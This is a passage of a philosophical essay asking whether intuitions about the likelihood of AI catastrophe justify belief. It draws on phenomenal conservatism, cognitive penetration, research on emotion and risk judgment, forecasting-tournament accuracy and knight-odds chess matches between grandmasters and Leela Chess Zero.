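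Smith also doubts that the objection depends on Bayesian theory. Someone might fear that he is a brain in a vat, receiving the false appearance of a mole on his left thigh. It would be strange if he rolled up his trouser leg, saw a mole, and felt relieved. Similarly, if Ana is worried that she is an alarmist, feeling alarmed should not reassure her.

### Improbable contents

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio object instead that the force of a seeming should depend on its content in ways that phenomenal conservatism ignores. On the natural version of the view, two equally strong, undefeated seemings are equally good reasons. They argue that one is a weaker reason if its content was much less probable than the other's to begin with.

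In one of their examples, 90 per cent of people who are ill seem ill to you, as do 10 per cent of those who are well. Your impressions are fairly reliable, with a likelihood ratio of 9. But if only one person in ten is ill, someone who seems ill to you has a 50 per cent chance of being ill. In another example, a painting strikes you as the most beautiful in the world. Suppose there are 100,000 paintings. The most beautiful one would almost certainly strike you this way, and each of the others has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. The probability that you are right is then just under 1 per cent.

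The same problem affects judgments of exact equality. If two sticks seem to be exactly the same length, they are probably only close in length, because near matches are far more common than exact ones and eyesight is imperfect. With figures that Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider generous, the probability of an exact match is below 2 per cent.

They take the standard version of phenomenal conservatism to imply that, without defeaters, a seeming makes its content more probable than not. To a defender who might call the low starting probability a defeater, they reply that the view would then be only that seemings make their contents probable except when they don't. This reply is strong, but Huemer's principle is only that seemings give "some degree" of justification, and each of these seemings raises the probability of its content. The impression of the painting raises it almost a thousandfold.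 The examples count mainly against the stronger assumption that clear and firm seemings justify outright belief.

Suppose Ana has a vivid intuition that an engineered disease will cause an AI catastrophe in 2041. If the probability of that exact event was 1 in 10,000 beforehand, a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise it only to about 1 per cent. The same ratio would raise the probability of an AI catastrophe at some time this century from 5 to 84 per cent. Ben faces the same difficulty if he vividly imagines one company solving the problem of control in 2031 and every other company adopting its method, because such a specific scenario also starts with a low probability.

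These examples do not show that AI catastrophe is improbable. A doctor can look up how many people are ill, but there are no such records of AI catastrophes. If Ana's arguments alone supported a credence of 0.4, a feeling with a ratio of 2 would raise it to 0.57. If Ben starts out 95 per cent confident in safety and his feeling has a ratio of 1, he will remain 95 per cent confident, because the feeling adds no evidence.

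Defenders could say that a seeming changes credences directly, without the person reasoning from "it seems to me that". Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of Bayes' rule allows this. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call this the oomph view, because it gives having a seeming more force than knowing that one will have it. It would explain why, after watching a close horse race, you might trust your own impression of the winner over a friend's without thinking you have better eyes. It would also let Ana and Ben each give their own feeling more weight than the other's.

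But if someone told you that the next painting would strike you as the most beautiful in the world, you would not conclude that it was. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio see no reason why having the impression should make such a difference. They also describe a person who is 92 per cent confident that things will not deceptively seem some way to her a moment from now. On the oomph view, she can expect to be 96 per cent confident when the moment comes, and she knows that her confidence will rise however things seem. It is odd, then, that she is not more confident already.

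Ana and Ben can apply the same test to themselves. Suppose a friend correctly predicts that catastrophe will seem likely to Ana after a weekend with worried researchers, or far-fetched to Ben after a week at the beach. If hearing the prediction would not change their credences, having the feeling should not change them either.

### When the content is itself a probability

It may seem to Ana that the chance of catastrophe is about 60 per cent. The eventual outcome would not settle whether this seeming was right, so she should compare different views of how strongly the present evidence supports expecting a catastrophe.

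Suppose she thinks the evidence supports a probability of catastrophe of either 60 per cent or 5 per cent, and gives the first possibility a credence of 0.1. Her credence in catastrophe is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 10.5 per cent. If her seeming is twice as probable when 60 per cent is the right figure as when 5 per cent is, her credence in catastrophe rises to 15 per cent. If it is ten times as probable, her credence rises to 34 per cent, and no ratio could raise it above 60 per cent. If Ben started from the same credences but it seemed to him that 5 per cent was right, a ratio of 2 in favour of 5 per cent would lower his credence in catastrophe to 7.9 per cent.

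An exact figure, like an exact match between two sticks, is also improbable. Ana probably cannot feel the difference between a 55 per cent chance and a 60 per cent chance, so her seeming can support only a rough range.

A more technical difficulty is that the usual Bayesian model can't represent someone learning from an intuition how strongly evidence supports a claim, because it assumes that a rational person already knows this. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider Weatherson's more flexible model, in which a person begins with a set of probability functions and discards some as evidence comes in. Ana might begin with functions on which the present evidence makes catastrophe 2, 5 or 60 per cent probable, and her feeling might lead her to discard the first two.

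Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio doubt that a mere seeming could justify this. Before the sticks seemed to match, it was reasonable to think that exact matches are rare, and it still is afterwards. Likewise, if 2 per cent was a reasonable reading of the evidence before Ana had her feeling, it remains one. Ben's feeling gives him no better reason to discard 60 per cent. If either of them had often been right about how strongly evidence supports a forecast, that would be a good reason to discard some of the functions, but other people would have the same reason.

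### What a phenomenal conservative can still hold

A phenomenal conservative can accept this arithmetic and still hold that Ana's feeling gives her some justification. White's limit requires her to have some credence that her feeling would not mislead her, but she need not have thought about that credence or be able to defend it. Unless she has evidence about her reliability, she can treat the ratio as somewhat above 1. This account also allows for defeaters, since evidence that the ratio is really 1 undercuts her feeling, and evidence with a ratio below 1 rebuts its content.

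This form of the view makes seemings less special. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio point out that it is just as plausible that a claim generally becomes more probable when some intelligent being believes it. Unless Ana accepts the oomph view, she has no reason to count her own feeling for more than Ben's merely because it is hers. A stranger who learned how catastrophe seems to each of them could also use both feelings as evidence. If Ana wants her feeling to raise her probability from 0.2 to 0.6, she needs a reason other than the feeling itself to think that its ratio is as high as six.

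## Intuitions shaped by fear, hope and prior belief

Ana can judge how much her feeling is worth as evidence by asking where it came from. Catastrophe may seem likely to her because she dreads losing everyone she loves. Ben may find it far-fetched because he hopes AI will help to cure his sister's illness. Philosophers discuss such cases under the name *cognitive penetration*, the influence of a person's beliefs, wishes, fears or moods on how things look or seem to them. Most of their examples involve eyesight.

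### The prospector and the angry face

In Markie's example, two people panning for gold look at the same gold nugget. It looks like gold to the expert because she has learned to recognise gold, and to the novice because he badly wants to find some. According to phenomenal conservatism, both have prima facie justification for believing that it is gold. Markie thinks the novice's wish should not make him as well justified as the expert's training makes her. McGrath (2013), in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Cognitive Penetration*, agrees that such cases refute the principle as it stands.

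Susanna Siegel, in *The Epistemic Impact of the Etiology of Experience*, describes Jill, who fears that Jack is angry with her. When they meet, her fear makes his face look angry to her. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Jill already believes for no good reason that Jack is angry, and her belief makes his face look angry to her, though an ordinary observer would see no anger in it. She does not know that her belief has had this effect and has no other reason to doubt her eyes.

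If Jack's looking angry to Jill justifies her belief that he is angry, then an unsupported belief has produced its own support. Phenomenal conservatives distinguished seemings from beliefs to avoid a result much like this, but the distinction does not help much if the belief can cause the seeming.

Siegel argues that an experience with this kind of history gives a person less justification than it otherwise would, and perhaps none, even if the person is unaware of it. She does not extend this to every faulty experience. Someone who hallucinates a jar of mustard because of a drug may still have good reason to believe the mustard is there, since the drug's effect on the brain is neither rational nor irrational. Jill's experience, however, comes from a process that resembles bad reasoning.

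It is uncertain whether beliefs and fears affect eyesight in this way. Siegel leaves the question to psychology, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her later book, *The Rationality of Perception*. In one experiment she discusses, white Americans under time pressure mistook pliers for a gun more often if they had just seen a picture of a Black man than if they had just seen a picture of a white man. An unpublished follow-up asked participants how they had reached their answers. Those who said they had seen the object made no such mistakes, and those who made the mistakes mostly said they "just knew". The prejudice therefore seems to have affected their judgment rather than what they saw.

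That result makes the examples about eyesight less convincing, but it should not reassure Ana and Ben, because their impressions of AI are much more like "just knowing" than like seeing. According to McGrath, when people think about a question, one claim regularly seems true to them because they believe another.

### Whether an unknown cause matters

Huemer accepts that Jill's belief that Jack is angry is justified once he looks angry to her. *Evidence Is Seemings* defends this with the example of a man who pets a dog but, because of a passing irrational belief, writes in his diary that he petted a black cat. Ten years later he has forgotten all this, reads the entry and believes it. His belief is reasonable because it fits the evidence he now has, even though an irrational belief produced that evidence. Huemer says that an appearance can likewise justify a belief even if an irrational belief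 produced the appearance.

He is probably right about the man with the diary, but Jill's situation differs in two ways. The man has good reason, independent of his original mistake, to think diary entries are usually true. He has also lost the old belief, so he is not using the entry to confirm something he already thinks. If he had written it last night and still remembered the cat this morning, reading it should not make him any surer. Jill still believes Jack is angry and takes his face as fresh confirmation.

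Ana would resemble the man with the diary if her sense of danger came from a fright she has long forgotten. She would be more like Jill if she already expected catastrophe and counted the fact that it *feels* likely as a further reason to expect it. Ben would also be like Jill if he had decided years ago that the worriers are wrong and treated the absurdity of their claims as a new discovery each time he read one.

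Other defenders of phenomenal conservatism try to explain why people find Jill's belief objectionable. Matthew Skene suggests that critics mistake a fault in Jill for a fault in her belief. Tucker holds that people like her have justification but are to blame for relying on a wish or a fear, and would not have knowledge even if they were right. In the 3:16 AM interview *phenomenology never goes out of date*, Siegel compares the puzzle to the case of a man who is repeatedly unkind to someone without realising it. He has a reason to stop, because he is being unkind, but in another sense he has none, because he doesn't know it.

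McGrath thinks replies like Tucker's work for some cases. Psychologists have found that people who want something to be true search their memories less hard for evidence against it. If Ben knows of several serious accidents with automated systems, and hope keeps him from thinking of them, he still has a defeater. Phenomenal conservatives can therefore agree that his belief is unjustified. The prospector's case is harder because the novice may have no contrary evidence in memory.

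McGrath explains that case by saying that the pebble looks yellowish to the novice, and his wish then makes it seem to him to be gold. If he had moved from the *belief* that it was yellowish to the belief that it was gold because of a wish, everyone would say that he had jumped to a conclusion. McGrath thinks people can make the same mistake in moving from one seeming to another, or from a belief to a seeming. A seeming that arises like this justifies belief only if the person had justification for the starting point, and if the starting point, together with what they know, gives the conclusion enough support. The novice doesn't meet this condition, but a trained birdwatcher does when a bird's general appearance makes it look to her like a pine warbler, because her knowledge of warblers supports the step from that appearance to the species.

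McGrath therefore restricts phenomenal conservatism to *receptive* seemings, which do not come from jumping to a conclusion. These can still be mistaken. In odd lighting, an object may appear to bulge because the visual system processes its shading as if light came from above. The person has not jumped to a conclusion, so they can reasonably believe that the object bulges.

This seems the best of the replies, and it is easy to apply to AI. If catastrophe seems likely to Ana because companies are building systems they do not understand, the seeming can justify her belief only if that fact and her other knowledge make catastrophe likely. If they don't, and dread fills the gap, the seeming adds no justification. The same is true of Ben if hope helps him move from "people have often wrongly predicted the end of the world" to "this danger is far-fetched". In both cases, whether to trust the feeling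 depends on the quality of an argument that other people can examine.

McGrath leaves open the case of a person who can make things look like gold at will, does so because he wants to believe he has found some, and then forgets what he did. The resulting impression does not come from anything like an inference, so McGrath's theory as it stands allows it to justify belief. He is reluctant to rule this out, because someone who took a pill that caused a lifetime of illusions, and then forgot taking it, would seem no less reasonable than any other victim of illusion. People do something similar, more gradually, when they read mainly what alarms them or mainly what reassures them, and eventually the future simply looks alarming or reassuring to them.

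### Thinking about the cause

Unlike Jill, Ana and Ben know that fear and hope might explain how things seem to them. In *Phenomenal conservatism and the problem of reflective awareness*, Moretti (2018) applies his argument about reflection to a woman to whom it seems that there is a cat on the mat. Once she realises that a clever camouflage or a drug could produce the same experience, she can no longer rely on the experience alone. She needs an independent reason to reject these explanations, for example that such illusions are rare.

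Moretti calls the justification that a seeming gives by itself "elusive" because a person can lose it just by thinking. He does not recommend examining every appearance, which would leave no time for anything else, but Ana and Ben have already begun to examine theirs.

McCain and Moretti later offered a different explanation of why the justification disappears. On their account, a hiker who sees a dog on the trail is justified in believing it is there because the dog strikes her as actually being there. Once she realises that she has only a representation of a dog, which could be inaccurate, the dog looks the same but strikes her as something that may or may not be there, so her experience no longer justifies the belief.

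This explanation is doubtful. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know about the illusion. Likewise, Ana could think about where her feeling came from and catastrophe could still seem as likely as before. Moretti's earlier argument avoids this difficulty because it depends only on her now needing a reason to trust the feeling, whether or not the feeling fades.

McAllister (2024), in *Seeming and reflective awareness*, denies that reflection is such a serious problem for phenomenal conservatism. As McCain and Moretti report his argument in *Defending Phenomenal Explanationism*, only *serious* possibilities of error remove justification. Suppose you seem to see a dog outside. If you did not get a good look and you know that there are coyotes in the area, you should worry that you are mistaken, but you need not worry that you live in a computer simulation. This distinction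 explains well why the woman can go on believing in her cat. But fear and hope are common sources of error about the future, so Ana and Ben have to treat them as serious possibilities of error too.

### Phenomenal explanationism

McCain and Moretti call their explanation-based rival to phenomenal conservatism *phenomenal explanationism*. In *Explaining Phenomenal Explanationism*, they say that a seeming justifies believing a claim only if its truth is part of the best explanation of the person's evidence, including the seeming itself, and that explanation is good enough. The person doesn't have to work out the explanation, and it doesn't have to be true. If someone skilfully frames an innocent woman for a crime, her guilt may be the best explanation of the police's evidence.

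If you seem to hear a dog barking next door, the best explanation is normally that a dog is barking. On their account of defeaters, you lose most or all of your justification for believing this if you know that you have just taken a medicine that makes people hallucinate barking, because the medicine explains what you hear at least as well. The novice prospector is in a similar position if he knows that he wants gold and that he has never learned to recognise it. Jill's case is less clear. If she has no idea that expectations can affect how a face looks, Jack's anger may still be the best explanation of her evidence, and the theory would then imply, as Huemer holds, that her belief is justified.

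McCain and Moretti also distinguish between kinds of appearance. Appearances justify believing a claim most strongly when they seem to present what makes it true, as the sight of the friend's smile does in Chudnoff's example. A "mere seeming", which comes with no sensation, gives hardly any justification. It makes believing a claim more reasonable than disbelieving it, but not more reasonable than suspending judgment. Ana's and Ben's impressions of the future look like mere seemings. If so, they could not justify a belief on their own even if nothing defeated them.

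Ana's feeling counts in favour of catastrophe only if the danger is part of the best explanation of why she has it. Dread would explain the feeling whether or not the danger was real, as with the alarmist whose feeling hardly changes the odds. Hope would explain Ben's feeling just as well. In *Problems for phenomenal explanationism*, Steup (2024) objects that the theory has trouble when two explanations are equally good. In his example, the lamp in his study goes out, and either a blown fuse or a dead bulb would explain it. He remembers that the fuse has never blown and that the bulb is several years old, so he should blame the bulb. McCain and Moretti reply that their theory gives the same answer, because these memories are also part of his evidence and favour the bulb.

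Ana needs evidence that, like the age of the bulb, helps decide between explanations of her feeling. Her case would be stronger if other frightening technologies had left her calm, or if the feeling had come before the dread. Ben's would be stronger if he had often found dangers plausible when he badly wanted them not to be real. Without such evidence, each will be tempted to choose the explanation that suits them. Huemer complains that people's judgments about which explanations are good are not independent of their judgments about which beliefs are justified. For example, someone who already expects catastrophe will find real danger a better explanation of Ana's feeling than her temperament.

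Two papers from 2026 criticise phenomenal explanationism. McAllister holds that people must base a belief on the explanation that supports it. He argues that most people are not disposed even to notice which explanation is best, in which case few of their everyday beliefs would meet this requirement. McCain and Moretti had already answered a similar objection by saying that a person need only *appreciate* the evidence, meaning that it seems to them to support the belief, or would if they thought about it. Hasan (2026), in *A Critique of Phenomenal Explanationism*, replies that requiring appreciation has counterintuitive results, and that the theory makes ordinary perception too intellectual.

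The problem of Jill also arises for the appreciation condition. If dread can make catastrophe seem likely to Ana, it can also make her evidence seem to support catastrophe, and hope can likewise make Ben's evidence seem to support optimism. The complaint about excessive intellectualism is less troubling here, since people already asking why a danger seems real to them can reasonably be expected to compare explanations.

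### What feelings do to judgments of risk

Whether dread and hope are good explanations of Ana's and Ben's feelings depends partly on how emotions affect judgments of risk. In *Risk as Feelings*, George Loewenstein, Elke Weber and colleagues (2001) argue that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered estimates of it, and that when the two conflict, the emotions often determine what people do. These emotions depend heavily on how vividly people can picture an outcome and how soon it might happen, but much less on how probable it is.

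Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) tested this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked students to choose between $50 and a chance to meet and kiss their favourite film star. When both were certain, 70 per cent preferred the money. When students had a 1 per cent chance of getting whichever they chose, 65 per cent preferred the kiss. In two other experiments, students said how much they would pay to obtain or avoid something at a given probability. The table shows the median answers.

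| Outcome | 1 per cent chance | 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| $500 towards tuition fees | $5 | $478 |
| $500 towards a holiday in Europe | $20 | $450 |

The probability rose 99-fold in each row. With that increase, the students would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing the money, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. The pleasant cases show the same tendency, as the students valued the small chance of a holiday four times as much as the small chance of help with fees.

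Emotion may not fully explain why people are insensitive to probability. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, point out that people can easily multiply $20 by a probability but cannot do this with an electric shock. They found that people were also fairly insensitive to probability when the outcomes were unemotional objects. Either explanation suggests that feelings about extinction are a poor guide to its probability, because extinction is both highly emotional and hard to express in dollars.

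However, the experimenters told these students the probabilities. Someone who would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a shock does not necessarily think the shock is likely. The experiments show that Ana could feel nearly as much dread at a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe as at a 60 per cent chance, and that Ben could feel nearly as much hope at a small chance of a cure as at a large one. They do not show that either feeling would change anyone's estimate of the probability.

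Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky (1983) tested estimates directly in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*. People read a newspaper-style account of someone's death and then estimated how many people die from various causes. Their estimates rose for many causes, and rose no more for causes similar to the one in the story than for others. A cheerful story lowered estimates. The finding needs some caution because it is old, concerns passing moods, and similar experiments on disgust have not held up well. If the finding is right, Ana might think AI catastrophe more likely after watching a film about a dying child, even though the film has nothing to do with AI, and Ben might think it less likely after hearing good news about his sister.

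Fear and anger can have opposite effects on how people judge risk. In late 2001, Jennifer Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez and colleagues had some of a national sample of 973 Americans focus on their fear about the September 11 attacks, and others on their anger. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) reports that the fearful group gave higher estimates of future risks than the angry group did. So emotions about AI need not all favour Ana's side. Her dread may raise her estimate while her anger at AI companies lowers it, and any anger Ben feels at people he regards as doom-mongers may lower his.

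The *affect heuristic* is the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits by how much one likes it. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people who were told that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits tended to judge it less risky afterwards, though they had learned nothing about its risks. Telling people that the risks were small likewise made the benefits seem larger. The habit is especially misleading for AI, because a system that could discover cures for many diseases could probably also do great harm. If Ben thinks catastrophe less likely after reading that AI has made a medical breakthrough, he may be moving his estimate in the wrong direction. Ana makes the corresponding mistake if she thinks AI more likely to destroy humanity after reading that it writes bad novels.

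### Sunstein and Roeser on fear

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad the outcome would be and little about how likely it is. In a small experiment, he asked law students how much they would pay to remove a risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the median was $25 for a risk of one in a million and $100 for a risk of one in 100,000. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $100 for both risks. The average payment still rose with the risk, so the students did not neglect probability completely. Sunstein fears that governments that respond to public alarm will spend heavily on vivid but improbable dangers and overlook duller ones that kill more people.

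The philosopher Sabine Roeser thinks emotion is treated too much as an obstacle to reason. In *The Role of Emotions in Judging the Moral Acceptability of Risks* (2006) and later work, she argues that emotions such as sympathy, indignation and fear can reveal what makes a risk unacceptable. A climber may accept a one-in-a-million chance of death on a weekend outing, while villagers may be furious if a factory exposes them to the same chance without asking them and the profits go to people elsewhere. The villagers may have judged the probability correctly and be angry about the unfairness and lack of consent, which a calculation of expected deaths leaves out. Roeser accepts that emotions can be mistaken, and wants people to examine them against the facts and other emotions.

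Roeser and Sunstein disagree about how much attention governments should pay to public fear. But Sunstein's evidence is about whether feelings change with probability, while Roeser's claim is about whether a risk is acceptable. Both could be right about the villagers if the villagers' anger correctly reflects an injustice and would have been the same had the risk been one in ten million.

Roeser's argument does not apply straightforwardly to likelihood. Exposing eight billion people to a danger without their consent may be deeply wrong, but that does not make the harm more likely. Emotion could still help indirectly. Indignation at a company's secrecy might lead Ana to notice that its managers have reasons to hide accidents, which would bear on the probability. Her evidence would then be what she noticed, and she could point it out to Ben whether or not he shared her indignation. Long practice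 can also make unease a useful warning, as it may for an experienced nurse, but nobody has had such practice with AI catastrophe.

Dread is also probably a poor guide to likelihood even when it is entirely appropriate. The end of humanity would be so terrible that a reasonable person might dread it at a probability of 1 per cent as well as at 60 per cent. The more appropriate dread is at both probabilities, the less Ana can learn from hers about which is correct. Huemer, who generally trusts appearances, favours discounting predictions of disaster. That does not justify trusting hope, however. Ben's hope for his sister may help him see, rightly, that delaying AI would be terrible for people who are ill now, but he would hope for the cure just as much if catastrophe were likely.

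## Checking intuitions about AI against outcomes

Even if Ana knew exactly how much of her feeling came from dread, she would not know how often feelings like hers are right. To learn that about their own feelings, she and Ben would each have to compare feelings like theirs with outcomes.

### Telescopes and eyesight

In 1998 the philosopher Robert Cummins argued that people should not trust philosophical intuitions until someone has calibrated them against facts known in some other way. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. The proper response was to point the telescope at something of known size, shape and distance and see how it distorted the image.

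In *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Irikefe explains why Cummins thinks intuitions cannot pass such a test. To check intuitions about knowledge, one would need another way to find out what knowledge is, such as a complete theory of it, and anyone who had that theory would no longer need the intuitions.

Irikefe replies that eyesight would also fail a demand for an outside check. An eye specialist who tests a patient with a chart reads it with her own eyes, and any colleague who tested hers also relied on eyesight. Checking sight by touch only raises the same question about touch. Memory has the same problem, since a person who compares a memory with a diary has to remember what the words mean. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects intuition merely because nobody can check it from outside. It does not show that intuitions are reliable or excuse people from checking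 those they can.

Forecasts are easier to check than intuitions about knowledge because the outcome eventually becomes known. By then the forecast is no longer needed, but the forecaster's record helps people decide how far to trust the next one. Extinction would leave nobody to keep that record, and survival would provide little evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose Ana puts the probability of a catastrophe this century at 60 per cent and Ben puts it at 2 per cent, and both assume the same risk each year. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 88 per cent on Ana's estimate and over 99 per cent on Ben's, so ten quiet years would favour Ben by a likelihood ratio of about 1.13.

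### Where intuitive skill comes from

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that intuitions go wrong, while Gary Klein spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions succeed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agree on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide cues that reliably predict outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

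The nurses who sense that an infant has sepsis meet both conditions. At first they could not say how they did it. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues they were using. Some were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Political experts do not meet the conditions when they forecast the distant future. Philip Tetlock found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

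People can feel equally sure in both situations. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt strongly that he could tell how well officer candidates would perform, and the feeling persisted after statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Kahneman and Klein say that confidence often depends on how consistent a person's information is, not on how good it is. This raises a problem for Huemer's suggestion that an appearance counts for more if it is firm and fits with the person's other appearances. Ana's impression may be firm because everything she reads agrees, and the same may be true of Ben's.

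Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician who seemed good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected them. Conversely, if Ana's warnings about AI led companies to take precautions that prevented a catastrophe, she would appear to have been wrong.

Intuitions about AI catastrophe don't meet the condition about practice at all, and they probably don't meet the one about regularity either, since the outcome depends on how companies and governments behave over decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the whole field of existential risk as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". Intuitions about AI progress are easier to check, because someone who writes down each January what AI systems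 will be able to do by December can compare dozens of guesses with results within a few years.

But skill at that task might not extend to predicting catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein think that most professionals are expert in only some of their tasks. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, an engineer could have excellent intuitions about what the next AI model will do in a test but no special insight into whether its successors will endanger humanity.

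### What the 2022 tournament got right and wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and climate change. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these outcomes with the participants' forecasts, which were considered judgments rather than bare intuitions.

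Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual participants could not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends. The institute points out that these rules had an advantage, because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

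Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability, in per cent, that each group had given to what AI systems actually achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

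The experts did better on every row. Multiplying the four ratios between the groups' probabilities gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts. But multiplying them is only valid if the results are independent, and all four came largely from language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

The experts had also put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times higher than the superforecasters did. This may be because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, rather than because people who worry about AI understand it better. That expectation happened to be right about AI but was wrong about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, experts expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated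 the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did.

The institute also tested whether participants' accuracy correlated with their estimates of the various long-run risks. The correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so neither Ana nor Ben can say that the better forecasters share their view.

This finding is weaker than it looks because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Random error in a measure multiplies its correlation with anything else by the square root of the measure's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. If the true correlation between skill and views of risk were 0.3, and the reliability of the accuracy scores were 0.25, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of only 0.15. A study of 169 people would fail to detect a correlation that small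 about half the time. More questions resolve in 2030, which should make the accuracy scores more reliable.

### A knight against a chess program

Some intuitions about AI are specific enough to test. In *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* (2023), Huemer imagines a chess match between Magnus Carlsen, then the world's best player, and the program AlphaZero, which has to start without one of its knights. He writes that Carlsen "is going to win every time", and that more computing power, more training or even perfect play by AlphaZero would not change the result. He adds that any chess player would confirm this. He infers that people could give themselves advantages over a superintelligent AI that no amount of intelligence could overcome. This is one part of his wider case against alarm.

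"Every time" was already slightly too strong. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played a match against the program Komodo at knight odds, as players call this handicap. He recalls in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he blundered and lost the first game, but he won the match convincingly, and the intuition looked sound.

The best later evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's ideas. In March 2024 a version of it lost to the grandmaster David Navara. Its developers then trained a network for games that it starts with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes an unofficial match in which the new network won 14 of 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results against Navara and Awonder Liang, whose ratings were almost identical.

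Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who works on the project, reported the games with Fabiano Caruana and Joel Benjamin in online posts. Blass (2025) and others discuss these posts in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Kaufman (2025) reports the games with Hikaru Nakamura in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. The time limits in the table are the minutes each grandmaster had for the game plus the seconds added per move.

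| Time limit | Grandmaster | Date | Wins, draws and losses for the grandmaster | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 min + 2 s | Navara | March 2024 | 4, 1, 1 | 75% |
| 3 min + 2 s | Liang | December 2024 | 0, 4, 6 | 20% |
| 3 min + 2 s | Caruana | January 2025 | 0, 1, 8 | 6% |
| 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | May 2025 | 1, 2, 13 | 12.5% |
| 15 min + 10 s | Lenderman | 2024 | 2, 2, 14 | 17% |
| 60 min + 30 s | Benjamin | January 2025 | 2, 5, 1 | 56% |

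In fast games, the intuition was nearly the opposite of the truth. Human players do much better with more time. Kaufman thought Nakamura, who was ranked second in the world, would be evenly matched at ten minutes plus five seconds a move. Benjamin, a former US champion rated well below Nakamura, narrowly won his slow match, though he won only two of the eight games.

Huemer did not mention a time limit and may have had slow games in mind. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a grandmaster rated about 2600 would have an even chance in slow games at knight odds. By the standard rating formula, a player 200 points stronger, roughly the level of the very best, would score about 76 per cent. The estimate rests on few such games. If it is nearly right, Carlsen would be the favourite but would not win every time.

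Huemer was right that a perfect opponent would beat any program that started a knight down. But he treated a position that is lost in theory as lost in practice, and people make mistakes. He was also partly right about computing power. Kaufman (2025) explains that searching too deeply makes the program play worse at these odds, because it rates every move as losing and picks the one that would delay defeat longest against a perfect opponent. With a shallower search, it can still choose moves that pose problems a person may fail to solve. The improvement came from training for this kind of game and from a search that suited human opponents.

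### From chess and benchmarks to catastrophe

Jonathan Weinberg and his colleagues ask for less than Cummins does. According to Irikefe, they think people can check an instrument on part of its range and trust it on the rest if they understand it well enough to expect it to work equally well there. Galileo could check his telescope on towers but not on lunar mountains, and his opponent Martin Horky used this against him. People now accept that the mountains exist partly because they know that light from the Moon behaves like light from a tower. To trust intuitions about AI catastrophe on the grounds that forecasts of AI progress have proved accurate, Ana and Ben would need a similar reason to think that both come from the same ability.

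Irikefe believes that some philosophical intuitions meet this standard because they are about situations that could easily arise in the world as it is. He compares people who judge such cases to chess players, who can make sense of unfamiliar moves because the board and pieces have not changed. Ana and Ben, however, disagree largely about whether an AI catastrophe could easily arise. The knight-odds games also suggest that an unchanged board isn't enough to make judgments reliable. Chess players had excellent feedback about what an extra knight is worth against human beings and older programs, but they misjudged its worth against a new kind of opponent. An AI system far more capable than its overseers would also be a new kind of opponent, so Ben, who thinks people could contain it, and Ana, who thinks they couldn't, should both be less confident.

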